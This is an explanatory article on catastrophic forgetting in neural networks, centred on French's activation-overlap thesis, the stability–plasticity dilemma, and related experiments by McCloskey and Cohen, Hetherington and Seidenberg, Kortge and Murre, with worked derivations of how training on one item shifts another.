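# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: French's activation-overlap explanation and the stability–plasticity trade-off

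## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the abrupt, severe loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains only on new material. Psychologists documented it around 1990 in small networks they used to model human memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the effect in 1989, after a network that had mastered one set of sums lost all of them while learning a second set. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) attributed the forgetting to overlap between the network's internal patterns of activity for different items. ("Connectionist" is an older term, common in psychology, for neural network models.) The problem persists in larger networks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures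 and Kudithipudi (2024) report that companies tend to retrain whole deep networks from scratch, at great expense, because updating them on new data alone does not work.

### Units, weights and representations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, positive or negative, which sets how strongly one unit drives the next. The input units take their activations from the problem itself, and every other unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the activation of unit j is

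a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

where a_i is the activation of a unit in the layer below, w_ij is the weight between the two, b_j is a constant belonging to unit j (its bias) and f is the squeezing function. The answer appears on the output units. Between input and output lies a hidden layer, or several, whose units neither receive the problem directly nor deliver the answer. The pattern of activation that an input produces in a hidden layer is the network's representation of that input.

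Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*. They describe a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, giving 2,600 weights. Twelve input units encode the first digit of a sum, twelve encode the second, and four mark the operation. Twelve output units represent the tens column of the answer, and twelve represent the ones column.

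These weights start at small random values, and training adjusts them by a method called backpropagation. When the network is given the problem 1 + 3, the training program compares its output with the correct answer, 04. The difference is the output error. The program then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that would reduce the error. A number called the learning rate scales the steps, and one run through all the problems in a set is called an epoch.

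The network uses the same weights for every sum, so a weight update meant to improve its answer to 1 + 3 also changes its answers to other sums, for better or worse. This does little harm while training mixes all the sums together, because if an update makes an old answer worse, the program corrects it when that sum next appears. Once the old sums stop appearing, their errors no longer affect the updates, so the program no longer corrects the old answers.

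According to French, how much training on one item disturbs another depends on how the items share units. In a local representation, each item has its own unit or units, shared with no other item. Marcus (2003) gives the example of a "furriness" unit, which the programmer sets to 1 if the thing described is furry and to 0 if it is not, and which represents nothing else. In a distributed representation, many units are active for each item and each unit serves many items. McCloskey and Cohen's code for digits is a small-scale example. Each digit activates three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 1 is 011100000000 and 2 is 001110000000. The two codes share two active units, and the fourth unit is active for 1, 2 and 3. What a network learns about 1 will therefore carry over in part to 2, which is often useful.

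The programmer chose the digit code used in the input. The hidden-layer patterns come from training, and ordinary backpropagation has no step that reserves particular units for particular items.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers knew well before 1989 that new training would disturb old learning, but they expected the damage to be slight. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

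McCloskey and Cohen tested this with addition. They first trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts, the sums of two digits from 1 to 9 in which at least one digit is a 1. Training continued until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 epochs. They then trained the same network on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after a second. It was 20% by the fifth trial, 1% by the tenth, and 0% by the fifteenth.

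A network of this design can learn both sets of sums together, so neither a contradiction between them nor a lack of capacity explains the forgetting. When McCloskey and Cohen presented problems in mixed order, the network learned the sums of all the digits from 1 to 9. Backpropagation can therefore find weights that get both the ones and the twos right. Hetherington and Seidenberg also got essentially the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units.

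Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied the problem in a different kind of memory task, in which people study items one after another and later say whether a given item was among them. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output, so a close match between the two can indicate that an item is familiar. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A second failure, less often remembered, was that their ability to distinguish studied items from unstudied ones either declined or fluctuated with more learning, when it should have improved.

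The forgetting was "catastrophic" compared with that of people. McCloskey and Cohen took their human figures from an experiment by Barnes and Underwood (1959), in which subjects learned a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". The subjects then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory for the first list declined gradually as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task of the same form, its memory for the first list collapsed. This task is hard for people because the second list requires a new response to every old cue. The arithmetic network forgot its earlier sums even though the later ones didn't require new answers to old problems.

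Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that the arithmetic simulation was also unfair because children do not finish with the ones for good before starting on the twos. Their worksheets mix old and new problems, and the problems tend to be ordered by the size of the sum, so the sets overlap considerably. When Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network this way, phasing old problems out slowly (a form of rehearsal), it still answered 91% of the ones correctly 35 epochs after it had last trained on them.

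The objection is a good one for arithmetic but weaker for the word lists, because Barnes and Underwood's subjects learned the two lists in strict sequence and still forgot gradually. Hetherington and Seidenberg themselves acknowledged that recognition experiments of the kind Ratcliff modelled present items in strict order, and fast enough to leave people little chance to rehearse. So although catastrophic forgetting in these networks depends on blocked training, people under similar conditions show far less of it.

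### Retention and savings

All the figures so far measure retention, which is performance on old material after new material has been learned. Even this simple idea needs a rule for scoring. For each problem Hetherington and Seidenberg calculated an error,

E = Σ_i (t_i − o_i)²

where o_i is the activation of output unit i and t_i its target, 0.9 for a unit that should be on and 0.1 for one that should be off. They also counted correct answers by McCloskey and Cohen's "best match" rule, under which an answer is correct if the network's output lies closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer. An output can thus be rather blurred and still pass.

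The second measure, savings, goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 work on memory. It is how much faster old material is to relearn than it was to learn the first time. A person who cannot recall a word of a poem from school may still relearn it in half the time, which suggests that some memory of the poem remained.

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this to the arithmetic network. They trained it for 40 epochs on the ones, then 40 on the twos, and then 40 on the ones together with the threes, which were new to it. The ones and twos had 16 problems each, with none in common. The table shows the network's performance on the ones. The first three rows are averages over five runs of their first simulation, and the last three come from their second, which they ran ten times.

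| Point in training | Mean error on the ones | Ones correct |
|---|---|---|
| End of training on the ones | 0.038 | 100% |
| After 1 epoch of twos | 0.734 | 54% |
| After 5 epochs of twos | 1.41 | 17.5% |
| After 40 epochs of twos | 1.73 | 12.5% |
| After 3 epochs of retraining | 0.23 | 86.3% |
| After 5 epochs of retraining | 0.11 | 97.5% |

The network did very poorly on retention, getting only one problem in eight correct. But five epochs of retraining reduced its error to 0.11, lower than the 0.144 it had reached after 15 epochs of the original training.

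Only part of this fast relearning came from memory of the ones. Over the first five epochs of retraining, the network did about as well on the threes, which were new to it, presumably because its weights already suited addition in general. Over the first 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, which is better evidence of savings. To check whether the threes were simply harder, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a fresh network on both sets from the start and found no significant difference between them. Some memory specific to the ones had therefore survived, though less than the jump from 12.5% to 86.3% alone would suggest.

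A network can do badly on retention but well on savings, because retention measures whether its current weights give the right answers, while savings measures how quickly it can relearn them. Training on the twos may change the weights just enough to ruin the network's answers to the ones, yet leave it needing much less training to relearn them than a network with random weights would need.

Hetherington and Seidenberg saw a similar effect in a much larger model that learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. After 250 epochs, it pronounced "tint" correctly. Twenty further trials on "pint", which is spelled almost the same but has a different vowel sound, steadily raised the error on "tint". Two trials on "tint" then reduced that error to below its level before the "pint" trials.

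They concluded that the old problems had not been "completely unlearned", and savings soon became a common measure. All the contributions to a later workshop report, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, used it, and French had already judged the 1991 experiments by the number of training cycles a network needed to relearn an old item. But a method that cuts relearning time does not necessarily keep the old answers available, so retention is the relevant measure for anyone who needs a correct answer without retraining.

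### The stability–plasticity dilemma

The forgetting of sums and word lists reflects a more general design problem, which the mathematician and neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg had been working on before McCloskey and Cohen ran their simulations. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name "stability–plasticity dilemma" to a 1980 paper. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive and Motivational Theory*, gives a full statement of the problem for any system that adapts. The system's mechanisms must be stable enough to resist changes in the environment that don't affect its success, and plastic enough to change quickly in response to those that do. He also puts the problem more briefly, asking, "How are stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos achieved?"

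One of Grossberg's examples is reaching for visible objects. In adults, the mapping from eye to hand seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when they wear prisms that invert their view, so the capacity for fast change must have been there all along. Something must therefore keep the mapping from changing in response to every passing signal. Grossberg argues that a single cell cannot distinguish signals that matter from those that don't, so the distinction has to come from interactions across the whole system.

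Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, apply the stability–plasticity dilemma to a system that learns to recognize categories. The system must learn about significant new events but remain stable when inputs are irrelevant or often repeated. They argue that a system with only one learning mechanism will either be too rigid to form new categories or keep recoding old ones endlessly. Their design adds a second subsystem that detects unfamiliar inputs and directs them to new categories. Standard backpropagation has no equivalent subsystem. Any error on the current example changes the weights, regardless of what they previously encoded.

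Catastrophic forgetting happens when a system errs far on the side of plasticity. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a work on the continuum between the two extremes, points out that too much stability interferes with encoding new information, although most research on neural computation has treated the two failures separately. Grossberg remarks that the settings an infant's brain uses to control an infant's arm should not survive into adulthood, and that catastrophic forgetting is a good property for this kind of motor learning. In the networks that concern French and later researchers, the old knowledge is worth keeping, but van de Ven and colleagues note that methods which reduce forgetting often leave a network less able to learn anything new. A network with frozen weights would have perfect retention, so a retention score means little without a score on the new material.

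## What did French claim, and why would overlap cause forgetting?

In 1991 French claimed that catastrophic forgetting is "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations" and that reducing the overlap reduces the forgetting. He could be right about the cause even if some other remedy worked better than reducing overlap.

French also wanted to explain why extra practice protects so little against forgetting. A network that has practised an association 1,000 times loses it as quickly as one that has practised it 100 times, which French thought unacceptable in a model of the mind.

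### From the look-up table to the distributed network

French argues from two extremes. One is a look-up table, which keeps each answer in an entry of its own. Adding an entry leaves all the others as they were, so a look-up table never forgets catastrophically, but it has no answer for an input that nobody has entered. The other is a fully distributed network, in which the representations of different items interact heavily. French credits this interaction with the network's ability to generalize to new inputs, and blames it for the forgetting. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

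1. Learning a new item damages an old one to the extent that their representations interact.
2. Local representations barely interact, and systems that use them keep their old items.
3. Distributed representations interact heavily, and networks that use them lose their old items.
4. The interaction consists of overlap, meaning activity in the same hidden units.
5. Overlap therefore causes the forgetting, and a network with less overlap will forget less.

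The two extremes alone are weak support for this, because a look-up table differs from a network in much more than overlap. It has no shared weights and does not learn from errors, and either difference could explain its stability. French therefore adds two systems between the extremes. They have what he calls semi-distributed representations, which use a few units per item.

One is Sparse Distributed Memory, which Pentti Kanerva described in 1988. It has a million storage locations and writes each 1,000-bit string to the roughly 1,000 locations whose addresses are closest to the string's own. Two unrelated strings share only about one location on average. The memory can store new strings without losing old ones until it holds somewhat fewer than 100,000. By then, the average location has been used to store nearly 100 strings, and the memory begins to lose old strings and fail to store new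 ones.

The other is ALCOVE, John Kruschke's model of how people learn categories. Each of its hidden units responds only to inputs close to the unit's own position, so a new input unlike the old ones activates different units. When the modeller widens the region each unit responds to, the representations overlap more and interference rises. This is better evidence than the look-up table because it compares two versions of one model.

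Catastrophic forgetting is related to crosstalk, an effect engineers already knew, in which a network loaded beyond its capacity cannot store a new pattern without damaging old ones. Sparse Distributed Memory fails this way when it fills up. French calls catastrophic forgetting "crosstalk with a vengeance" because a single new item can disrupt everything a standard backpropagation network has learned, even when the network is far from full.

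### Activation overlap

To test the thesis, French needed a number for overlap. Activation overlap takes the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averages over the units:

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_j min(A_j, B_j)

where A_j and B_j are the activations of hidden unit j for items A and B, and n is the number of hidden units. In French's example, item A produces the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and item B produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller activations are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.3.

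An overlap of 0.3 is close to the maximum here. Most of the units are nearly off for A, so even A's overlap with itself is only 0.325.

French suggests that the interference between two representations is directly proportional to their activation overlap. The hidden-layer patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of 0, and French holds that they cannot interfere, whatever the weights from the hidden layer to the output. The output for the first pattern depends only on the weights from the first hidden unit, and the output for the second depends only on the weights from the third. French does not derive the proportionality, but these networks' learning rule yields something close to it.

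### How a step on one item moves another

Take a single output unit that adds up its weighted inputs without squeezing the total. Its output for item A is

o_A = Σ_j w_j A_j

where w_j is the weight from hidden unit j. Suppose the network has learned A and now trains on B. Under the delta rule, the error-correcting rule that backpropagation extends to hidden layers, each weight changes by

Δw_j = r e B_j

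where r is the learning rate and e is the output error on B, the target minus the output. If a hidden unit is off for B, its weight stays the same, and the more active the unit, the more its weight changes. When A comes back, it produces the same hidden activations as before, but they now pass through altered weights. Its output has moved by

Δo_A = Σ_j Δw_j A_j = r e Σ_j A_j B_j

The final sum is the dot product of the two patterns, which is calculated by multiplying the two activations at each unit and adding the results. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on parallel distributed processing (another name for connectionism), derives the same relation.

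The dot product of French's two patterns is 0.04 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an output error of 0.5, one training step on B moves the output for A by 0.048. The same step moves the output for B by 0.054, because the dot product of B with itself is 1.08. The output for A therefore moves 89% as far as the output for B, even though the step does not depend on A's correct answer. If the patterns are instead (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), their dot product is 0 and the output for A does not move.

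One step shifts A's output by only 0.048, but training repeats the step. If the hidden patterns stay fixed and training continues until the error on B is gone, the shifts add up to 0.5 × 0.96 / 1.08, or about 0.44. The learning rate cancels out of this total, so smaller steps slow the forgetting but don't reduce the final amount.

The calculation also shows why the many small weight changes may not cancel out the way Hinton and colleagues hoped in 1986. Activations between 0 and 1 are never negative, so the changes at every hidden unit that both items use shift A's output in the same direction. They can cancel only if the network also trains on other new items whose errors have the opposite sign.

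If activations can be negative, two items can share units without interfering. *Learning in PDP Models* gives the patterns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Every unit is fully active for both, yet the patterns are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is 0, because the two units on which they agree cancel the two on which they differ. At the workshop that *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* summarizes, Stephan Lewandowsky reported that recoding a network's inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 significantly reduced forgetting.

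French's claim that patterns with no overlap cannot interfere has one exception, which arises when the output unit has a trainable bias. The bias acts like a weight from a hidden unit that is fully on for every item, so it adds 1 to every dot product. With the same learning rate and error as before, a step on B then moves the output for A by 0.05 even when the two patterns share no active units. French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, points out that any hidden unit with the same non-zero activation for every item becomes, in effect, a bias unit.

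### Overlap does nothing without an error

Overlap alone cannot cause forgetting, because the shift in A's output is a product that also includes the output error for B. If the network already gives the right answer for B, that error is zero and the weights don't change, however much A and B overlap. French took account of this in a 1993 contribution to the same workshop, stating that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large output error.

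*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a deep network in which only the last layer of weights keeps learning. Old outputs again change little when the old and new inputs produce dissimilar activity in the layer below. But if the second task is identical to the first, overlap is at its maximum and the network forgets nothing. Calling forgetting a "direct consequence" of overlap is therefore too strong. In a network with fixed hidden patterns and no output bias, overlap is necessary for interference but not sufficient.

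The direction of the error matters as well. Suppose the network has not quite mastered A and still has an output error e_A on it. For a small step on B, the squared error on A changes by approximately

−2 r e_A e Σ_j A_j B_j

This is a case of pairwise interference, the change in error on one example (A) caused by a training step on another (B). If both outputs are too low, the step on B also improves A. For example, if both targets are 1 and both outputs are 0.5, the step raises the output for A to 0.548. If the target for A is 0, the same rise increases its error.

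Shared activity helps when two items need the same answer and hurts when they need different ones. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, concludes that interference and generalization are essentially the same effect, which people call good or bad depending on the task.

Recent work on larger models comes to similar conclusions. According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), training on a new task does not update features that are inactive during that task, and the worst forgetting occurs when two tasks share features but need them to contribute in conflicting ways. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning using a minimal model of how language models recall facts, and the product of error and overlap also appears in that model.

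The delta rule also explains why overtraining gives little protection. Once the network answers A correctly, the error on A is close to zero, so further practice hardly changes the weights. The weights and the overlap with B are much the same after 1,000 rounds of practice as after 100.

### How well the minimum stands in for the dot product

French's measure uses the smaller of two activations, whereas the derivation uses their product. When every activation is 0 or 1, the two agree, and activation overlap is the dot product divided by the number of units. When both activations lie strictly between 0 and 1, the product is smaller than the minimum (for two activations of 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5), so French's measure gives moderate activity too much weight. The table compares the two measures on French's own pairs and on two invented ones, again with a learning rate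 of 0.1 and an output error of 0.5.

| Pattern for A | Pattern for B | Activation overlap | Dot product | Shift in A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.055 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.45 | 1.62 | 0.081 |

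A training step shifts the old answer about one and a half times as far for the concentrated pair in the fourth row as for the evenly spread pair in the third, even though the concentrated pair has slightly less overlap by French's measure. Interference is therefore not strictly proportional to activation overlap, and a method could lower the overlap score while increasing interference through the output weights.

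*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) proposes using the dot product instead of the minimum. It also notes that researchers can calculate activation overlap and pairwise interference at every step while a network learns a single task, whereas retention and relearning measure only how one task affects another.

### The weights below the hidden layer

So far the hidden patterns have stayed fixed, but backpropagation also changes the weights from the input to the hidden layer, and with them the patterns themselves. The formulas in *Learning useful representations*, a course text, show how. For the weight v_kj from input unit k to hidden unit j, with a single output unit, they give

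Δv_kj = r e w_j B_j (1 − B_j) x_k

where x_k is the activation of the input unit for item B. The factor B_j (1 − B_j) is the slope of the squeezing function, here the S-shaped sigmoid. It is largest, at 0.25, when the hidden unit is half active. At an activation of 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.09, and at 0.01 or 0.99 it is about 0.01.

French's account of this step is right for a hidden unit's outgoing weights but incomplete for its incoming weights. French argues that both change little when the unit is nearly off and much more when it is highly active. The change in an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation. But incoming weights also change little when the unit is nearly fully on, because the sigmoid's slope is close to zero at both ends. They change most easily when the unit is half-active.

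Kortge reports a similar point from David Rumelhart, one of the developers of backpropagation, that large initial weights push units towards the ends of the sigmoid during training. Later training then changes those units' weights less and interferes less with what they represent. Kortge compared standard backpropagation networks with small, medium and large initial weights, and the results supported Rumelhart's analysis.

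To see what this does to old answers, it is possible to combine the changes in both layers. For a small step on B, the output for A moves by approximately

Δo_A = r e [ Σ_j A_j B_j + S Σ_j w_j² A_j (1 − A_j) B_j (1 − B_j) ]

where S is the dot product of the two input patterns. The added term depends on overlap in the input as well as on activity in the hidden layer. The arithmetic network's overlapping codes for 1 and 2, for example, make sums that contain these digits overlap before they reach the hidden layer.

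Suppose S is 3 and every outgoing weight w_j is 1. For the evenly spread pair in the table, the added term is 0.74, and the shift in A's output grows from 0.055 to 0.092. For the concentrated pair, the term is only 0.05, and the shift is 0.083. The evenly spread pair now interferes more, in line with French's measure. With outgoing weights of 0.5, however, the order would reverse again. Activation overlap is a rough guide to interference, and its accuracy depends on the rest of the network.

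Zero overlap still protects A after this addition. If every hidden unit is fully off for at least one of the two items, every product in the formula is zero, so a small step on B has no effect on A through either layer. A sigmoid unit never reaches exactly 0, so in practice the protection is very strong but not total.

### Kortge's rival diagnosis

A year before French's paper, Kortge had blamed forgetting on the learning rule, arguing that a multilayer network can learn items one after another if it changes its weights differently from standard backpropagation. Kortge noted that orthogonal patterns do not interfere with each other, and that a network does not have to reduce its error by the fastest route. Half of all possible directions of weight change reduce the error on the current item to some degree, so a different rule could use one that does less damage to old items.

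The "novelty rule" makes that choice by altering one term in the weight change. In the notation used above, standard training changes an output weight by r e B_j, while Kortge's rule changes it by

Δw_j = r e N_j

where N_j is the novelty of unit j's activity. The output for an old item A then shifts by r e Σ_j A_j N_j, which is small if the novelty pattern is nearly orthogonal to A's. The network still uses its ordinary activations to produce answers.

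Kortge worked with encoder networks like Ratcliff's, which reproduce the familiar parts of a pattern correctly but not the unfamiliar parts. Kortge therefore defined the novelty of an input as the input minus the network's output. Feeding this difference through the first layer of weights gives the novelty pattern for the hidden layer.

In one of Kortge's experiments, networks with 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units learned 15 random patterns in sequence, without returning to earlier ones. They forgot less with the novelty rule than with standard backpropagation. The difference mattered more when Kortge made the patterns similar by flipping each element of a single prototype with a probability of 0.25. Two such patterns match on about 62.5% of their elements, compared with 50% for unrelated ones. Networks trained on these patterns with standard backpropagation forgot heavily, even with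 four times as many units in each layer. Networks trained with the novelty rule showed very little interference.

Kortge acknowledges that the rule learns each pattern more slowly. In French's example, a step that used only the part of B's pattern orthogonal to A's would leave the output for A unchanged, but would move the output for B only about a fiftieth as far as an ordinary step. The definition of novelty also assumes that the network has to reproduce its input, so it does not apply directly to a network that has to learn sums. Kortge describes the definitions as heuristics. In preliminary runs, the rule stored information less well than backpropagation in small networks that trained for a very long time on each pattern.

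Kortge and French both trace forgetting to the dot product between an old item's activations and the pattern that multiplies the error in the weight change, and both try to shrink it. French changes the hidden representations themselves, through a procedure called activation sharpening, whereas Kortge changes only the pattern used for learning. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, later counted Kortge's method among those that reduce the overlap of representations, by recoding the inputs to make them orthogonal. That description fits the weight changes but not the activations, which still overlap whenever the network answers. Kortge's results therefore limit French's 1991 thesis to standard backpropagation, because a different learning rule can avoid much of the forgetting even when representations overlap.

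## What happened when French reduced the overlap?

French tested the overlap thesis in 1991 by training networks to produce hidden patterns that overlap less. In an earlier attempt, he and T. C. Jones had given different connections different learning rates, which worked in very small networks but not in larger ones. The new method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activation of the few most active hidden units and lowers the activation of all the others.

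### Activation sharpening

The experimenter first chooses k, the number of units to sharpen. For each training item, French's procedure then runs as follows:

1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activations.
2. Calculate a new activation for every hidden unit. For the k most active units, A_new = A_old + α(1 − A_old). For the others, A_new = A_old − αA_old. The number α is the sharpening factor.
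3. Treat the difference between the new and old activations as an error, and backpropagate it to the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Feed the input forward again, this time all the way to the output.
5. Backpropagate the output error through both layers as usual.

The two formulas move each chosen unit's activation a fraction α of the way towards 1, and every other unit's the same fraction of the way towards 0. Suppose two items have the patterns (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5), and one unit in each is sharpened with α = 0.2. The new activations are (0.68, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.68, 0.40, 0.40). If the network reached them, activation overlap would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and the dot product from 1.10 to 0.86. One weight update moves the activations only part of the way to these values, but the procedure repeats on every pass. If nothing opposed it,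 sharpening would drive the patterns towards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which don't overlap.

Sharpening works only if the two items favour different units, and the procedure never compares one item's pattern with another's. In French's own example of overlap, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) are both strongest in the third unit, so sharpening would push both towards (0, 0, 1, 0). Their activation overlap would fall from 0.30 to 0.25, but their dot product would rise from 0.96 to 1, so training on one would do more damage to the other.

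The extra backward pass does not depend on the output error, so sharpening continues after the network has learned the right answer. French hoped that longer practice would therefore make a pattern sharper and harder to unlearn, but the 1991 results include no comparison of longer and shorter practice.

French also suggested that inhibitory links between the hidden units could sharpen one unit without the extra pass, because the most active unit would reduce the activity of the others. It was less clear how such links could sharpen two or more units.

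### The 1991 experiment

The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. French trained it on eleven associations, with a learning rate of 0.2, a sharpening factor of 0.2 and a momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each weight change over into the next). The network then learned one new association. French then chose one of the original eleven and counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn it.

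The table gives French's averages over twenty runs. The last column is k²/8, the number of sharpened units two items would share on average if each item's k units were chosen at random from the eight.

| Units sharpened | Mean cycles to relearn an old item | Sharpened units shared by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard backpropagation) | 330 | – |
| 1 | 81 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 175 | 1.1 |
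| 4 | 326 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 346 | 3.1 |

Sharpening two units cut relearning time to about a sixth of the standard figure. Sharpening four or five gave no benefit, and sharpening more than five made relearning significantly slower. French also measured the activation overlap among the eleven original patterns at each setting and reported that relearning time generally rose and fell with it.

The chance figures suggest that overlap would climb again because any two items have to share more of the eight units as each item uses more of them. Sharpening two units worked better than sharpening one, although by this count one should work best. This may be because eight units are too few for each of the eleven items to have its own.

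The rise and fall supports the thesis better than a single comparison with standard training would have. Every sharpened network went through the extra backward pass, so if the pass itself had caused the benefit, it should not have disappeared at four units.

In French's account, while a new association is still forming, its activity is spread over many units and can damage many old weights. Sharpening has to concentrate that activity before it does much damage, so French recommended a low learning rate with a relatively high sharpening factor. In preliminary experiments, lowering the learning rate while holding the sharpening factor constant did reduce forgetting. The learning rate can affect forgetting here because the hidden patterns change during training, unlike in a network where they are fixed.

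The experiment was limited to one tiny network, with one new item and one old item per run, and it measured only savings. When French first presented the old item again, the network did very badly. The error on the worst output unit was almost always above 0.95, and the average error was above 0.5. French gives no separate retention figures for the sharpened networks, so the results don't show that sharpening kept any old answer available.

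French also reported no control for general learning speed, so some of the drop from 330 cycles to 53 could have occurred because the network learned any association faster. Hetherington and Seidenberg had controlled for this by comparing how quickly their network relearned old sums and learned new ones, and found that it relearned the old sums faster.

The 500-cycle limit on every run matters less. If French counted unfinished runs as 500 cycles, the averages for the slowest networks are too low, and the advantage of sharpening one or two units was larger than the table shows. The limit would also hide differences among the slow networks, so the similar figures for standard training and for four and five sharpened units may not reflect similar performance.

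A more basic problem is that sharpening also alters the total activity in the hidden layer and pushes units towards the ends of the sigmoid, where their incoming weights change less. Kortge's experiments with large initial weights had already linked the second effect to reduced interference. The 1991 experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of reduced overlap.

### Support from Murre, and a problem with the average

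Murre provided independent support the next year in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (1992). He reviewed six approaches to reducing interference, including sharpening, and concluded that all of them worked by reducing or circumventing overlap in the hidden layer. He also analysed Ratcliff's first series of simulations and attributed nearly all the interference to such overlap. Backpropagation gave items within one list sufficiently distinct patterns, but the patterns were almost random between lists because the network never trained on both lists together.

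According to Murre, about half of the hidden units are normally active for any item, and two shared active units can be enough to erase an earlier item almost completely. This would explain a surprising result in Murre's simulations, where enlarging the hidden layer from five units to twenty had almost no effect on forgetting and, if anything, made recall slightly worse. Two random patterns that each use half the units share a quarter of them on average, or about one unit in a layer of five and five units in a layer of twenty.

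Murre counted shared units, whereas French averaged shared activation over the whole layer, and the two measures can disagree. If two items share two fully active units and nothing else, their activation overlap is 0.4 in a layer of five units but only 0.1 in a layer of twenty. The dot product of their activations is 2 in both layers. Adding idle units therefore lowers French's score without making the shared units less vulnerable.

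### The voting records

At the 1993 workshop, French reported that sharpening was ineffective for large data sets, because a layer with only a few active units can form only a limited number of different patterns (*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* gives a short account). The 1994 paper describes a test in which sharpening did harm.

French trained a network with 16 input units, ten hidden units and one output unit to identify the party affiliation of 50 members of the US Congress from their 1984 voting records. French then invented ten "maverick" members, who voted like Democrats on six key issues but declared themselves Republicans, or the reverse. Once the network had learned the mavericks, it had completely forgotten the original 50. French again measured savings.

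Networks with sparse representations did significantly worse than those with more distributed ones. In 1991, sharpening one or two units had cut relearning time by at least three quarters, while sharpening four had not reduced it. This time, sharpening four units brought relearning time down to the level of standard backpropagation, and sparser representations left it higher.

French's explanation starts from the average hidden patterns for Democrats and Republicans under two-unit sharpening. Their activation overlap, averaged over all ten hidden units, was low mainly because most of the units were inactive for both parties. The remaining overlap was concentrated in a few heavily used units. Training on the mavericks changed those units' weights, which disrupted the answers for both parties, and hardly any other active units were left to "come to the rescue".

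Two invented pairs of patterns show how this can happen in a layer of ten units. In the sparse pair, item A has units 1 and 2 at 0.9, item B has units 1 and 3 at 0.9, and the remaining units in each pattern are at 0. In the distributed pair, A has the first five units at 0.6 and the other five at 0.1, and B has the reverse.

| Measure | Sparse pair | Distributed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation overlap | 0.09 | 0.10 |
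| Dot product of A and B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Shift in A's output, as a share of the shift in B's | 50% | 32% |
| Average difference between A and B at each unit | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The sparse pair has slightly less overlap, but training on B changes its output for A more. If the hidden patterns stay fixed and the network fully corrects an error on B, the output for A changes by half as much as the output for B in the sparse pair, and by about a third as much in the distributed pair. Spreading B over more units helps because each weight then needs a smaller change.

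The mavericks made this kind of damage especially likely. A member who votes like a Democrat but must be classified as a Republican produces a large output error, and correcting it pushes the network toward misclassifying the Democrats it has already learned. The network with standard training also forgot all 50 members, so the comparison is only about how quickly each network recovered.

French's evidence that overlap causes forgetting is indirect. The overlap that matters is between the mavericks and the original members, but the patterns French published compare Democrats with Republicans within the original set. A maverick who votes like a Democrat will probably activate the Democrats' units even if the Republicans barely activate them. The patterns are also averages over a hundred runs, so they don't show how much the two parties overlapped in any single run.

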